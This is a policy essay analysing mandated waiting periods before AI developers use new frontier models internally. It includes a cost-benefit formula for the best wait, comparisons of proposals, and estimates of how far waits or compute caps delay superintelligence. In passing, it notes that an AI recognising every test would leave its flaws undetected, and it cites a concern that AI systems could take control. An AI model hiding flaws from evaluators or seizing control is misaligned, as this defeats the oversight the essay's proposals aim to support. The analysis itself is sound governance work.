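annawang's rule also addresses how a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. It would apply as soon as a checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Suppose "substantially" means five points on some scale, and each checkpoint gains two. If the auditor compared each checkpoint with the one before, the rule would never apply. Compared with the last model to complete its wait, the third checkpoint is six points better, so the developer has to wait.

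The longest proposed wait comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested that developers should wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. If a developer trains a new model every two months, its researchers would be using one that is four or five generations old.

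| Proposal | What the developer may not do | When the clock starts | Length | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline for a law | Use a much stronger model to improve later ones | End of training | 60 to 90 days at first | Other uses |
| Anthropic's experiment | The same, for each model that advances the frontier | End of training | 14 days | Other uses, including safety and security research |
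| annawang's rule | Use a checkpoint internally | Filing of its hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Safety testing, further training, emergency use |
| AI Futures Project's lag | Use a model for AI research | End of training | About nine months | Other uses |

*If it's not safe for the public*, by Brinton, proposes that developers use only publicly released models for their own research, rather than wait a fixed period before using a new one. Outsiders would then have some chance to find a model's faults before developers used it to help build the next one.

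At the end of November, Amodei's version was still an early outline, not a bill. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), but they concern China rather than waiting periods. Twelve days before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had worked out what slowing AI would mean in practice, and that doing so would eventually require writing a bill.

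### Choosing how long to wait

Suppose a developer waits w weeks before using a model and loses c for each week it waits. The model has a serious flaw with probability p. Testers find flaws at a rate of λ per week, so the chance that they miss an existing flaw in w weeks is e^(−λw). The developer can fix any flaw the testers find, but a missed flaw later causes harm H, which the developer gives a weight D between 0 and 1. The expected total loss is then cw + pHD × e^(−λw).

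Another week is worth waiting if it reduces the expected harm by more than c. The best wait is therefore ln(pλHD/c)/λ, or zero if that is negative. If p is 0.1, λ is 0.5, H is 100 and c is 1, a developer that gives later harm its full weight (D = 1) should wait 3.2 weeks. If the tests find nothing in that time, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 2%. The best wait falls to 1.8 weeks if D is 0.5, and to zero if D is 0.2.

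D, the weight a developer gives to later harm, may be low because the developer is impatient. If the harm comes a year later, a developer with a monthly discount factor δ of 0.992 gives it a weight of 0.91 and waits three weeks, while one with a δ of 0.9 gives it a weight of 0.28 and waits five days. D may also be low because other people suffer most of the harm. A perfectly patient developer that expects to bear only a fifth of the harm has as little reason to wait as an impatient one with a D of 0.2. A legal minimum wait can correct for either cause.

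For D = 1 and p = 0.1, the table shows how large the harm must be for each proposed waiting period to be the best one. The unit of harm is the loss from a week's delay.

| Wait | Harm needed if λ is 0.5 | Harm needed if λ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 41 | 115 |
| 14 days | 54 | 122 |
| 60 days | 1,450 | 236 |
| 90 days | 12,400 | 362 |
| Nine months | about 6 billion | 4,940 |

When testers find flaws quickly, they have found almost all of them well before 60 days, so only an enormous possible harm justifies waiting longer. A wait of two or three months makes more sense for serious flaws that are slow to find. If the AI recognises every test, testers have no chance of finding a flaw and waiting is useless however great the possible harm, so tests the AI can't recognise would help more than a longer wait.

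The formula assumes that testers start finding flaws on the first day, but they may first have to build new tests. If that takes two weeks, the best wait in the example becomes 5.2 weeks. A wait of exactly two weeks would be worse than none, because the developer would lose two weeks of use and then start using the model just as the tests were ready. Anthropic's 14 days, half the EU code's norm of 20 business days, are therefore much more useful for testing if evaluators have prepared their tests in advance.

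### Waiting alone and waiting together

A developer loses more by waiting if its rivals don't wait. Suppose it loses 1 per week if every developer waits, but 4 per week if it waits alone and falls behind. With the other figures as before and a D of 1, the best wait for a developer acting alone is about three days. If the weekly loss reaches 5, it shouldn't wait at all.

If the developer waited 3.2 weeks alone, it would lose 12.9 from the delay and still face an expected harm of 2. Using the model immediately would mean an expected harm of 10, so the developer is better off not waiting. If a common rule makes all developers wait 3.2 weeks, each developer's total loss is only 5.2. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to wait alone while supporting a law that makes everyone wait. Informal promises would be harder to rely on, since each developer could get ahead by breaking its promise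 while the others waited.

Anthropic's choice fits this pattern. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links this gap to pressure from investors and competitors. In the formula, for the best wait to fall from 60 days to about 14, the weekly cost would have to roughly double if λ is 0.1, or rise about 27-fold if λ is 0.5.

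Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects this reasoning and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. The disagreement depends partly on what would happen if one company stopped. If a rival would soon create the same danger, stopping alone prevents only part of the harm, though it might persuade others to stop.

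Developers sometimes accept delays that no law requires. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had already paused some of its training that year, says it has taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

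### How much a wait would slow progress

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast danger, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. The calculation above concerns risk evaluation, but a waiting period can also be a form of restraint. It might then be useful even if nobody tested the model, because it would give researchers and governments more time to prepare for more powerful ones.

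*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and suggested that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much of that time the waiting periods would provide, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up AI research. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

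Häggström estimates that a 14-day wait would cause 84 days of delay over six generations of models. He deliberately assumes that research stops completely during each wait, so the estimate is best read as a generous upper figure for six generations.

A calculation shows why the delay to superintelligence can still be longer than the wait itself. Suppose the speed of research depends on the best model that researchers may use. With a wait of L days, they start using each new model L days after it is ready. Whenever better AI would have made research 1% faster, the wait delays research by about 1% of L. These delays add up to roughly L × ln(S), where S is the factor by which AI speeds up research before superintelligence arrives. If S is 10, a 14-day wait causes a delay of about 32 days and a 60-day wait about 138, fairly close to the published figures. The approximation becomes less accurate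 for longer waits. If AI didn't speed up research, S would be 1 and the wait would cause no delay.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports results for two earlier milestones. The table combines these results with Gould and Bostock's estimates.

| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
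|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

These estimates agree well, but they come from models built by the same group, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They also assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might slow progress less. Anthropic's six-week training delay has far less effect than a repeated wait. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, but thinks this is slightly too low.

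On these figures, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. If each additional day of waiting also delayed it by about two days, developers would have to wait around six months to delay it by a year.

### Limiting research computing instead

A cap on the computing power developers use to make AI more capable would slow progress more directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a developer that uses 64% of its computing power for this research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and that governments should use the time to agree on something more lasting.

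A cap on AI R&D compute works immediately, whereas a waiting period has little effect until AI contributes a lot to research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a waiting period has longer-term benefits that a cap lacks. Otherwise, they would support whichever is politically easier.

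Both policies need inspection. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, including how much computing it used and which model it ran, and that independent auditors check the logs. The logs could also show whether a developer had used a new model too early. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would be too easy to cheat but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

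A fixed waiting period guarantees testers time to examine a new model before it is used, although that time is wasted if nobody uses it for testing. A cap makes each new model arrive later but doesn't guarantee this time.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions how much delay matters compared with safety work. Gan models a developer that divides its computing among customers, safety research and capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also exposes people to the risks of each level of AI for longer. In the baseline case, moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, without delaying any advance. Also slowing capability research reduced the chance by at most one more percentage point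 under the best rule Gan tested. The figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works and on limits to how much service customers can lose, but they suggest that a wait may achieve little if developers don't do more safety work during it.

### Why a date is not enough

Waiting sixty days does not by itself prove anything about a model. In a company post that Deutscher describes, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before AI passes each new capability threshold. Amodei's outline includes a similar rule alongside the waiting period. Anthropic also sets such conditions for itself. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, and it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

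Rules that depend on proof of safety require somebody to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and prefers limits on research computing to such rules. An auditor can check whether a fixed waiting period has passed much more easily than whether an argument that a model is safe is sound. A developer in a hurry also has a reason to interpret unclear evidence favourably, but it can't reinterpret the length of a fixed waiting period.

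These advantages support setting a minimum date and also requiring evidence. annawang's rule partly does this, since the developer must spend the wait on safety testing. But under a rule that only bans certain uses, the developer could leave the model untouched for two months and learn nothing.

Some flaws won't appear in any test that fits into the wait. CFG's *why we should regulate ai before deployment* argues that misalignment and dangerous capabilities may become apparent only once a system operates in complex real-world conditions. Such flaws can shorten the best wait, because they leave less for tests to find. If they account for half of the 10% risk in the earlier example, the best wait falls from 3.2 weeks to 1.8. The developer has to manage the remaining risk in other ways, such as limiting what the model can do at first and watching it closely.

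Brinton's rule would let public use of a model provide some of the missing evidence. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly argues against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, a model may have influence inside the company for months while outsiders cannot observe it. But public release exposes customers to any flaws, so it is a poor way to discover the most dangerous ones.

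If testers find a flaw and the developer retrains the model, the corrected version has a new hash, so under a strict reading of annawang's rule the developer would have to wait again. This could discourage it from correcting small faults. As an alternative, annawang mentions letting the developer rely on tests of a sufficiently similar checkpoint, but the auditor would then have to judge what counts as similar. Developers could limit the delay under a strict rule by filing checkpoints regularly. With a new checkpoint every week and a 10-day wait, the newest usable one would be between 10 and 17 days old.

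### Rivals abroad and smaller firms

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. According to Parekh, Amodei says the US is rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would use up about one third to two thirds of that lead.

Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, and both would be less advanced. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, including export controls, and has time to take reasonable precautions. But Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, far longer than the American lead of at most a year, and so favours pausing AI research and then seeking an international agreement. Amodei considers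 a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that domestic critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for advocating AI regulation. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic would be among the first companies bound by the waiting period. According to Parekh, Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would not have to wait.

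The charge is stronger for a smaller firm that is trying to catch up. Suppose an established developer's researchers would work 30% faster with its new model than with the previous one. The developer would then lose about 14 days of progress during a 60-day wait. If a newcomer's previous model is much weaker, so that the new one would double its researchers' speed, it would lose 30 days over the same wait. The newcomer could reduce this loss by using a competitor's released model, if the competitor allowed it. Required audits and risk assessments would also be a greater burden for a company with fewer staff and less revenue to pay for them.
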